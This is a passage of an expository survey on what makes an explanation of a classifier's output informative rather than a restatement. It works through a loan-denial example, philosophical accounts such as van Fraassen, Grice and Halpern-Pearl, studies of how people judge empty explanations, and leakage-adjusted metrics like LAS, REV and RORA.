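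### Reasons that are sufficient most of the time

Minimal sufficient reasons can be too long for people to take in, especially for models with many inputs. Izza and colleagues study a looser standard, which requires only that the output be the same in most of the cases that an explanation covers. Formally, a set of features *X* qualifies if

Pr(κ(*x*) = *c* | *x* agrees with *v* on *X*) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. They treat all possible inputs as equally likely. In one example, a decision tree has three inputs and a minimal sufficient reason contains two of them. One of those two produces the same output in 15 of 16 cases by itself, or 93.75%, so it is enough if the threshold is 93%.

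The looser standard makes minimal sets harder to find, because adding a value to a set that is enough can now make it not enough. For the loan applicant, "high debt" alone gives a 75% chance of denial, but "high debt and no default" gives only 50%. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the algorithm checks "low income" first, as before. Deleting it would leave "high debt", "no default" and two irrelevant values, with a 50% chance of denial, so the algorithm keeps it. It keeps "high debt" for the same reason. It then deletes "no default". Either of the two values it kept would now be enough alone, but it keeps both because it has already checked them.

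A second pass would find the shorter explanation here. In other cases, repeated passes can get stuck because the algorithm can't delete any single value, even though it could delete several together. Izza and colleagues found that this rarely happened in their experiments.

A more serious objection to the shorter explanation is that it leaves out the applicant's debt, which was necessary for her denial. If she hears only about her income, she won't learn that paying off the debt would get her the loan. A low threshold can remove even more. The model denies 62.5% of all possible applicants, so at a threshold of 60% an explanation that includes no values qualifies. Lowering the threshold therefore shortens explanations partly by removing details that the output depends on.

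### Scarlet, red and coloured

Deletion can remove a value but can't make it less precise. This doesn't matter when every input is a yes/no answer, as in the original loan model. But suppose another model receives exact amounts and denies anyone who earns less than $30,000 and owes more than $20,000. One denied applicant's minimal sufficient reason is "she earns $19,432 and owes $31,050". Neither value can be deleted, yet the explanation covers hardly anyone else.

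Stephen Yablo gives an example of this fault in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle didn't need to be scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. But it did need to be red and not just coloured, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. Yablo argues that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, which means including what the effect required and leaving out the rest. By this standard, the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red.

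Likewise, "she earns less than $30,000 and owes more than $20,000" is proportional to the denial. Her exact income and debt are too specific, like "scarlet", and "she has an income and some debts" is too general, like "coloured".

Under James Woodward's version of proportionality, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), a description of the cause should tell people when a different cause would have changed the effect, without drawing distinctions that make no difference to the effect. If a pigeon pecks at triangles of any shade of red, "red or not red" describes the options better than "scarlet or not scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at some triangles that are not scarlet and ignored others.

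Laura Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016) that this standard does not reliably favour "red". Suppose someone describes the options as "scarlet or cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so every change in the cause makes a difference. The description seems to meet Woodward's standard even though "scarlet" is still more specific than "red".

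Woodward could reply that the options have to include every possible case, which "scarlet or cyan" does not. But Franklin-Hall argues that explanations then become far too general. Other things besides a red target might make the pigeon peck. The description that best separates pecking from not pecking would put everything that makes the pigeon peck in one category and everything else in another. The explanation would then be "something happened that makes the pigeon peck", which is almost uninformative.

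The loan model has the same problem. "Low income and high debt" is an imperfect guide to when the verdict would change, because people who have defaulted also get denied. "She meets one of the conditions for denial" is a perfect guide, but it is close to a restatement. Proportionality works well for choosing between "scarlet", "red" and "coloured" once someone has supplied those options, but excluding descriptions that work only by referring to the effect requires another criterion, such as a permitted vocabulary.

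### Descriptions of neurons that are too narrow or too broad

Researchers have to choose the right level of detail when they describe what a component of a network responds to. For a neuron, they usually write a short description of the inputs that activate it. "Black cats" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to all cats, and "animals" is too broad for one that responds only to dogs. Many researchers now have language models write these descriptions, so they need an automatic way to score them.

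Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 possible scores, including those from 19 earlier methods. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active for pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the first three. Three of the scores are:

- *Recall*, the share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the description.
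- *Precision*, the share of the inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU), the number of inputs that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Perfect precision is like sufficiency, because every input that fits the description activates the neuron. Precision therefore doesn't penalise "dog" for being too narrow a description of the pet neuron, and recall doesn't penalise "animal" for being too broad. Researchers often test a description by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, so even "picture" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron.

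They then tested all 18 scores on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew or could approximate well. They took the list of inputs that fit a neuron's description and either removed about half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

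The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the scores:

| Score | Neurons for which it fell when the description became too narrow | Neurons for which it fell when the description became too broad | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
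| Correlation on a selected sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because neurons often respond to rare things. Suppose a neuron is active for 10 inputs out of 10,000. A description that fits those ten and ten others is 99.9% accurate, but its IoU is only 0.5. A description that fits no inputs would also be 99.9% accurate.

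The last row of the table concerns a method that Bills and colleagues used in 2023, when they had one language model describe the neurons of another. To save effort, they calculated the correlation on a sample in which half of the inputs activated the neuron strongly and the other half were random. If a concept is rare, a small random sample will include few of the inputs that fit an overly broad description without activating the neuron, so the excess breadth hardly changes the score. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that some of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues had fairly low F1 scores despite very high correlations on such samples.

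Random additions only crudely imitate a broad description, since real mistakes are more like "animal" for "dog". But when the researchers used real broader categories, the results were almost the same. They also tested how well each score picked out the correct descriptions of neurons with known functions, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, while IoU scored 0.81, recall 0.67 and correlation on a selected sample 0.66. Precision scored 0.80 even though it had failed the test for narrow descriptions, which shows that a score can be good at separating right descriptions from wrong ones in general while missing one kind of mistake.

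A description of a neuron sometimes needs the word "or", because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, "cats" is too narrow a description of its general behaviour, and "cats or cars" is right. But as an explanation of why the neuron activated on a single image of a cat, "it shows a cat or a car" is flawed because the mention of a car is needless detail.

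Even the scores that passed would allow both kinds of worthless explanation under some conditions. A list of the three images that activated the pet neuron matches exactly those images, so it gets a perfect IoU on the original six. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on inputs that weren't used to write them. The list would fail such a test on new images of pets.

Testing on new inputs doesn't rule out the description "things that activate this neuron", because it gets perfect recall, precision and IoU on any data. In practice, a person or a language model usually has to decide whether each input fits the description without seeing the neuron's activity. Nobody can do that with this description, so it fails the test. If evaluators could look up the neuron's activity before answering, it would score higher than almost any useful description.

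## Judging an explanation by the question and the listener

An applicant who asks why the model denied her may want to know why it didn't approve her, or why it didn't pass her case to a human. A good answer to one question can be useless as an answer to the other. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so it depends partly on the context in which someone asks. He thinks philosophers went wrong by treating explanation as a relation between only a theory and a fact.

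In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen takes the distinction between semantic and pragmatic properties from the philosopher Charles Morris. Who "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, and van Fraassen thinks that "explains" depends on context in a similar way.

### The parts of a why-question

In his theory, a why-question has three parts:

- The *topic* is the fact to be explained.
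- The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may mean the apple and not the pear, or may mean that he ate it and did not refuse it.
- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be a request for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

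A direct answer consists of four claims: the topic is true, the alternatives are false, some further statement A is true, and A is relevant in the way the question asks for. The word "because" adds only the last of these. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. "Because the milkman's clatter woke me" is an answer if the person wants to know what led up to it. If the person wants a motive, the clatter doesn't count as one, and he would say that he had no real reason.

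Some why-questions should be rejected. It makes no sense to ask why Peter and not Paul has a disease if both have it. A question should also be rejected if accepted knowledge implies that it has no true answer. For example, physics gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay, but it can't explain why a particular atom decayed now and not later. For the same reason, if a language model refuses a request the second time but not the first, the question of what in the request made the difference should be rejected.

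### Denied and not approved, denied and not referred

Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. Measuring favouring requires setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true, as Aliseda's conditions also require, because no answer can raise a probability that is already 1. What else to set aside depends on context, and he admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose it.

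The loan model needs a third possible outcome to show how this works. Suppose the bank adds a sixth yes/no input, whether the applicant already has an account there. If the model would have denied someone who has an account, it now refers her to a loan officer. This applicant has no account, so the model still denies her. The table counts the outcomes for all 64 possible applicants:

| What someone knows besides the rule | Denied | Approved | Referred |
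|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| "Low income and high debt" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| "No account" | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| "Under 30" | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| All six values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Denied" | 20 | 0 | 0 |

"Low income and high debt" fully answers "why denied and not approved?", because the model approves nobody who has both. It doesn't help answer "why denied and not referred?", because denials and referrals remain equally common among these applicants. "No account" answers that question. "Under 30" leaves all the proportions unchanged, so it answers neither question.

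The separation isn't perfect. "No account" also favours denial over approval, changing the odds from 20:24 to 20:12, because people with accounts are never denied outright. But with an account she would have been referred, not approved. To exclude this answer, she would have to ask only for facts that would have led to approval if they had been different, a restriction that belongs to the relevance relation.

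Favouring doesn't exclude either kind of worthless explanation. The list of all six values and the restatement "denied" both rule out every alternative, so they get the highest score on both questions.

The restatement looks even better when we compare it with other answers. Van Fraassen says one answer *screens off* another if, once someone knows the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the topic. In his example, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Once someone knows that Janet applied to the history department, learning that she is a woman doesn't change her chance of admission. The department therefore better explains her rejection.

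Suppose a language model refuses 95% of requests about explosives. If someone already knows that the model refused a request, learning the request's topic can't make the refusal more certain. If they know only that the request was about explosives, learning that the model refused raises the probability of refusal from 95% to 100%. The restatement "it refused" therefore screens off the real reason, but not vice versa. Van Fraassen applies this test only to answers that are already relevant, so the relevance relation has to exclude the restatement first.

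### Whether any truth can explain any other

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that van Fraassen had placed no restrictions on the relevance relation. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, sets out a version of the argument that Kitcher later published. For any two true statements A and B, if the contrast class is B and not-B, and the relevance relation is defined to hold only between A and this question, then A is the only direct answer to "why B?"

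This method can make "the bank has a branch in Leeds" the only answer to why the model denied the applicant. If A and B are the same statement, it can also make "the model denied her" the only answer.

In Kitcher and Salmon's own example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another date that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer. They thought van Fraassen should reject the question but that his theory gave him no grounds to do so.

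Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), Lloyd and Anderson quote this passage and, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, argue that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory. Accepted science determines which factors can be relevant, and the context only selects among them. Since accepted science doesn't include astrology, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy too.

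Cani agrees, and adds that the question can't even arise where nobody accepts astrology. Lloyd and Anderson are more careful, because by van Fraassen's definition a question arises unless accepted knowledge rules out every possible answer, and science may not have ruled out every astrological one. They say people can still decline to answer the question as a request for a scientific explanation.

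Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated this kind of reply and argued that if van Fraassen restricts relevance, he has to accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories, so in practice both sides will accept and reject the same explanations.

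A restriction that comes from accepted theory excludes the restatement for every listener, whichever side is right about realism, so part of van Fraassen's criterion is semantic. That part works well for the loan model, whose rule makes income, debt and default relevant to a denial but doesn't make the denial relevant to itself. It works less well where the theory is incomplete. If nobody has a good account of how a language model comes to refuse, we can't use the background theory to determine whether "the refusal direction was active" cites a relevant factor or only names the refusal.

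The relevance relation can also separate statements that are equivalent given the theory. In van Fraassen's example, atomic structure and characteristic spectrum each identify a sample as sodium, so according to atomic physics a sample has one exactly when it has the other. But the structure may explain the sample's behaviour when the spectrum doesn't. Likewise, a relevance relation can accept "low income and high debt, or previous default" and reject "denied", while a test for equivalence given the model's rule could not distinguish them.

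Van Fraassen also uses relevance to explain why some explanations don't work in reverse. The height of a tower normally explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round. In a story he made up, a servant claims that her master chose the tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace every evening, and van Fraassen concludes that in this context the shadow explains the height. Kitcher replied that the builder's intention, not the shadow, explains the height. His reply is persuasive, and it also applies to the bank's rejection letter. Someone can deduce from the letter that the model denied the applicant, but the letter isn't why the model denied her.

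### Grice's maxims

Boutilier and Becher left it to conversational rules like Paul Grice's to exclude restatements. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims. The maxims of *quantity* are to give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. The maxim of *relation* is to be relevant.

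"The model denied you because its output was deny" gives the applicant too little information. The five-value list gives her too much, because her age and address are irrelevant.

The list misleads her as well as wasting her time, because listeners assume that speakers are following the maxims and draw conclusions from that assumption. If the bank's letter mentions that she is under 30, she will reasonably conclude that her age counted against her. That belief about the model is false, even though every item on the list is true and the items together guarantee the denial.

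A restatement can convey something in the same indirect way. Grice discusses "War is war", which is uninformative if taken literally, so the listener has to work out why the speaker said it. Someone who says "it refused because it refused" may be hinting that she can't or won't say more. In another example, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the south of France". He infers that the speaker doesn't know the town, because speakers also shouldn't say things they lack evidence for. These inferences fail when a program prints the same sentence after every denial, because nobody chose that sentence with the particular applicant in mind.

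Harding and colleagues turn Grice's ideas into a mathematical model. They take "denied because A" to mean that A was a cause of the denial. A *literal listener* rules out every possibility where A was not a cause and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A *pragmatic speaker* chooses her words by predicting how the literal listener would respond, and a *pragmatic listener* interprets her words assuming she chose them this way. If a fact trivially counts as its own cause, "denied because denied" rules out nothing, so a speaker who wants to inform the listener has no reason to say it.

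In one example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. He can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outdoors. If he already knew about the trip, or knew that it had rained in Rome all week, he would still wonder why she was tanned.

The maxims alone can't separate explanations from other useful information. Harding and colleagues discuss Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. Learning about the pills might make it less surprising that he hasn't become pregnant to someone who doesn't know whether men can, but the pills aren't the reason. Harding and colleagues therefore build causes into the meaning of "because" and use the maxims only to choose among the causes.

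### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl put the listener's knowledge into the definition of explanation itself. They describe what she knows by the set of *contexts*, or possible situations, that she hasn't ruled out. In the basic version, she knows how causes produce effects but not all the particular facts. A statement X explains a fact to her if it meets four conditions:

1. **Established fact.** The fact is true in every context she considers possible.
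2. **Cause.** In every one of those contexts where X is true, X is a *sufficient cause* of the fact. This means that X contains a cause of the fact, possibly along with irrelevant additions.
3. **Minimality.** No part of X meets the cause condition by itself.
4. **News.** X is false in at least one context she considers possible, so she doesn't already know it, and true in at least one other, so she hasn't ruled it out.

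Roughly, X is a cause of a fact if changing X would have prevented the fact, perhaps with some other things set to different values. An applicant's previous default therefore counts as a cause of her denial even if she also had a low income and high debt, because the default would have made the difference if her income had been higher.

An engineer who knows the original five-input rule and has seen the model's output, but not the applicant's file, can narrow the 32 possible applicants to 20.

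| Proposed explanation of the denial | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| "Denied" | News |
| "She does not qualify", if this only means that the model denied her | News |
| "Denied, and not urban" | Minimality, because "denied" meets the cause condition by itself |
| The five-value list | Minimality |
| "Low income" | Cause, because a default might be responsible |
| "Low income and high debt" | None |

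The definition gives the right result in every row without anyone having to remove "denied" from a list of permitted statements. It also rules out the paraphrase that Kaplan's definition allowed, because the news condition doesn't depend on wording. "Previous default" passes all four conditions too, although it is false of this applicant. Halpern and Pearl say that anyone who wants explanations to be true can easily add that condition.

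Minimality also fixes a fault in Gärdenfors's theory, which requires an explanation to be uncertain and to make the fact more likely. "Denied, and not urban" meets both requirements, because the engineer doesn't know where the applicant lives and the statement guarantees the denial. That guarantee gives it the highest possible explanatory power.

Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes "denied" as an explanation of the denial for every listener. A listener who has seen the output already knows that it was "denied", and for one who hasn't, the denial isn't an established fact. The definition's conditions are about what the listener knows, but they have the same effect on restatements as a semantic criterion.

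For other explanations, the result does vary with the listener. If the engineer already knows that the applicant's income is low, "high debt" is a complete explanation, and "low income and high debt" contains more than it needs. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) has a similar example about classifying images. If the listener already knows that the creature in an image has eight eyes and no stinger, its seven legs fully explain why it was classified as "unknown".

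The news condition can seem to conflict with ordinary speech, since people say "that explains it!" about things they have just learned. Halpern and Pearl reply that the new information is an explanation relative to what the person knew before learning it.

### Where the definition fails

The news condition is either met or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose again that the loan model calculates a risk score and denies everyone who scores above 50. To an engineer who is certain that the cut-off works, "the applicant's score was above 50" isn't news, so it explains nothing. But if she allows a 0.1% chance that a bug caused the denial despite a low score, the same statement meets the condition.

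Halpern and Pearl grade explanations by how probable they are and by how strongly they would have led the listener to expect the fact. They use these measures to mark down weak explanations, such as citing oxygen to explain a forest fire. A listener who was almost certain that oxygen was present learns little from being told so, and oxygen hardly makes a fire more likely. But the score does well on both measures, because it is 99.9% probable and makes a denial almost certain. "Low income and high debt" is only 40% probable before the listener reads the file, if the 20 possible applicants are equally likely. A slight doubt about the score is therefore enough for a near-restatement to count as an explanation and rank above a useful one.

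Harding and colleagues' model handles this better. They accept the established-fact condition but reject the other three, so informativeness becomes a matter of degree. The engineer would learn almost nothing from hearing about the score, which would remove only about 0.1% of her probability, while "low income and high debt" would remove 60%.

The applicant herself is a harder case because she knows her own income and debt but not the model's rule. For listeners like her, Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include both a claim about how causes work and a statement of particular facts. In their example, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who already knows about his job can learn from an explanation of how asbestos causes cancer.

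However, their formal definition applies the news condition only to the particular facts. The applicant already knows all five facts about herself, so under this definition nothing about her finances can explain the denial to her. This conflicts with what Halpern and Pearl say about Mr Johansson. Applying the news condition to both parts of an explanation together would solve the problem, because she doesn't know that low income and high debt together lead to denial. It would still exclude "denied". That statement is its own cause without any claim about how causes work, so minimality would remove any such claim added to it, leaving only what she already knows.

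A definition for classifiers needs to cover listeners who don't know the model's rule. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) represents a listener by the set of inputs she can see, and illustrates this with a loan application. This suits the engineer, who is unsure which applicant the model denied, but not the applicant, who can see all the inputs and is unsure of the rule.

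Halpern later revised the definition. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) presents the revised version, which has three conditions: X must be a sufficient cause of the fact in a stricter sense, no part of X may be enough alone, and the listener must consider it possible that X and the fact are both true. This version has no news condition, and "denied" passes because changing the output would change the output and fixing it would fix it. Excluding restatements therefore requires either adding the news condition back or treating explanations the listener already knows as trivial.

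### Whether listeners notice empty explanations

A bank could skip the definitions and ask applicants whether its explanations satisfy them, but this would work only if people could recognise a restatement.

The best-known evidence that they can't comes from a copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters approach 120 people who were about to make copies at a university and ask to go first. Some experimenters gave no reason. Others said "because I have to make copies", which only repeats the request, and others said they were in a rush. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed:

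| Reason given | Small request | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small requests, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a request without thinking about it. The groups for the small request had only 15 or 16 people each, so the difference between 60% and 93% comes from about five people.

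The experiment also measured whether people agreed to a favour, which they might do without thinking the reason was good. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* (1985), Folkes found that people agreed less often when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled, so they must have been paying some attention to the content of the reason.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested how people judge explanations. They wrote good explanations and bad, circular ones for 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Its circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the reasoning.

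Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were from −3 to +3. These are the averages for 81 people with no training in neuroscience:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The participants could recognise a plain restatement and rated it as unsatisfying. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of circular explanations by almost a full point and hardly affected their ratings of good ones. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience were also swayed by it. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

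Later research supports the main result. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications and found an effect, but it was small and varied a lot between studies. It was stronger for ratings of satisfaction and understanding than for judgements of whether an argument was convincing. *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found similar effects in other sciences when an explanation included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation.

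Explanations of language models often have this structure, since they answer a question about behaviour by describing the network's internals. Going by these results, people without training might dismiss "it refused because it declines such requests" but accept "it refused because its refusal direction was active", even if nobody has shown that "refusal direction" is more than a name for the behaviour.

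Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copying-machine experiment to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" explanations, which looked like reasons but conveyed no information. People trusted the system about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is only weak evidence that the two kinds produce equal trust.

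Two larger studies from 2025 used language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model cited sources. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

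Both studies show that people's confidence can rise without the explanation giving them good reason for it, though neither used circular explanations and both concern whether an answer is correct, not why the model gave it. The result on length matters especially for overly specific explanations, because a bank that chose its letters by how confident they made applicants might prefer the five-value list to "low income and high debt". To find out which explanation gives applicants more information about the model, the bank could ask them to predict what the model would do if they paid off their debts or turned thirty.

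## Measuring whether a written explanation only repeats the answer

*Simulatability* is how well an observer given an explanation can predict the model's output. One way to measure it is to ask applicants what the model would do if they paid off their debts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation, in which the observer sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed one. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer to that input.

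Forward simulation gives a restatement the highest possible score. Suppose the bank gives an observer the applicant's file and an explanation, and asks what the model decided. Anyone who reads "denied because the model's output was deny" will answer correctly. The explanation "low income and high debt" helps only if the observer realises that the model treats this combination as grounds for denial.

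This problem affects any explanation in ordinary language, because nothing stops the writer from including the answer. *Label leakage* is an explanation's giving away the model's answer, so that someone can read the answer from it without the input. (Encoding, in which a method hides the answer in its choice of inputs, is a disguised form of leakage.)

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that controls for leakage. Their observer is T5, a language model from 2019, which they train to predict another model's answers. T5 makes three predictions in each case: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. The score, LAS, then takes three steps:

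1. Put a case in the leaking group if T5 predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
2. In each group, take T5's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, and subtract its accuracy with the input alone. This is the group's gain.
3. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight however many cases it contains.

For example, suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, T5 gets 40 answers right from the input alone and all 80 right with the explanation, a gain of 50 percentage points. For the other 20, the explanation makes no difference. The raw gain over all 100 cases is 40 points, but LAS is the average of 50 and 0, which is 25.

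Hase and colleagues tested the score on two collections of questions for which people had written explanations. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life. e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the human explanations with those of four systems built from T5. These are the results for CoS-E:

| Source of the explanations | Observer's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS |
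|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explains the answer it has chosen | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that explains every option and then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that explains first and then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| A model that answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The model that explains its chosen answer does better than people on plain accuracy, but its LAS is too close to zero to show that its explanations helped.

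Three of the researchers checked T5's judgments by doing its task themselves in 600 cases. They agreed with T5 in 78% of cases about whether the explanation leaked the answer, and in two-thirds of the disagreements they saw a leak that T5 had missed. They also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. This is another reason not to rely on people's ratings to exclude restatements.

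### What the adjustment leaves in

LAS reduces the reward for restatement but doesn't remove it. In the example with 100 cases, all 80 leaking explanations could have read "the answer is B", and LAS would still be 25. Within the leaking group, LAS compares an observer who has the leak with one who doesn't, so the leak itself still produces a gain.

In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and one of the options is exhaustion. The model's explanation is that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which just joins the question to the answer. T5 and the human observer both classed it as leaking and gave it the highest possible score for a single case.

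The equal weighting causes a different problem when nearly every explanation leaks. As estimated with T5, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. The remaining 3% of e-SNLI cases therefore determine half of the LAS score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the LAS score is undefined.

Such high rates in human explanations also suggest that leakage isn't always a fault, and Hase and colleagues say they don't treat it as one. In the loan example, an observer who has learned the model's rule can predict a denial from "low income and high debt" without seeing the applicant's file. By definition, this explanation leaks just as "the output was deny" does. Every other sufficient reason also leaks, because it guarantees the output. A test of whether the answer follows from the explanation therefore can't distinguish a reason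 for the answer from a restatement of it.

Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that helped the observer, with a penalty for leaking the answer. In one system, this reduced leakage on CoS-E from 86% to 75%. But across the four comparisons that used their more stable training method, only one change in LAS was statistically significant. Many good explanations leak the answer, so a stronger penalty might have taught the models to leave out good reasons.

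### Comparing an explanation with an empty one

Another approach is to write a restatement deliberately and measure what an explanation adds to it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (*REV*, 2022) start with a "vacuous rationale", a sentence that only joins the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

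They then train two evaluators to predict the answer. One reads only the vacuous sentence, and the other reads the vacuous sentence and the explanation. The score for a single case is

REV = log P(answer | explanation and vacuous sentence) − log P(answer | vacuous sentence),

where each probability comes from the matching evaluator. A positive score means the explanation added something that supports the answer. A score of zero means it added nothing, and a negative score means it pointed away from the answer.

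Chen and colleagues applied REV to human explanations from four collections:

| Collection | Task | Average REV of the human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | Questions about how one quantity affects another | 1.39 |
| ECQA | Everyday multiple-choice questions | 0.79 |
| CoS-E | Everyday multiple-choice questions | 0.24 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.08 |

The low score for e-SNLI makes sense because most of its explanations follow a template such as "A implies B". If someone asks why "a dog running in the surf" implies that a dog is at the beach, an explanation of that form only repeats the verdict. CoS-E already had a reputation for poor explanations, and ECQA for better ones.

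On ECQA, LAS scored the vacuous sentences high and REV scored them low. For 230 questions, Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether explanations from four sources justified the answer and how much each explanation added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the crowd workers did, while LAS reversed two of them.

An explanation can have a high REV score even if it is false or the answer it supports is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that two early language models wrote before answering everyday questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of them correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's average REV was higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3. Both models usually wrote reasoning that supported the answer they then gave, whether or not it was correct.

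A more basic problem is that the vacuous sentence contains the answer. A reader who understood it would already be certain of the answer, so no explanation could make her more certain. REV can therefore be above zero only when an evaluator is still unsure of the answer after reading that sentence, and a better evaluator would give good explanations lower scores. Van Fraassen's measure avoids this problem by setting aside the knowledge that the fact is true.

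### Teaching the evaluator to ignore the answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection to REV and take the opposite approach. They keep the answer out of the comparison and try to stop the evaluator from using any part of the explanation that leaks it. Their method has three stages:

1. **Find the leak.** A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues assume that it is too simple to follow an argument, so any words it relies on are probably leaks.
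2. **Change the leak.** Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the question and the correct answer as they were. An explanation that ended "The answer is True" now also exists in a version that ends "The answer is False".
3. **Ignore the leak.** An evaluator learns to predict the correct answer from all these versions. A penalty in its training discourages it from using anything that works in some versions and not in others.

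The RORA score is the average log probability this evaluator gives the correct answer, minus the average from an evaluator that sees only the question.

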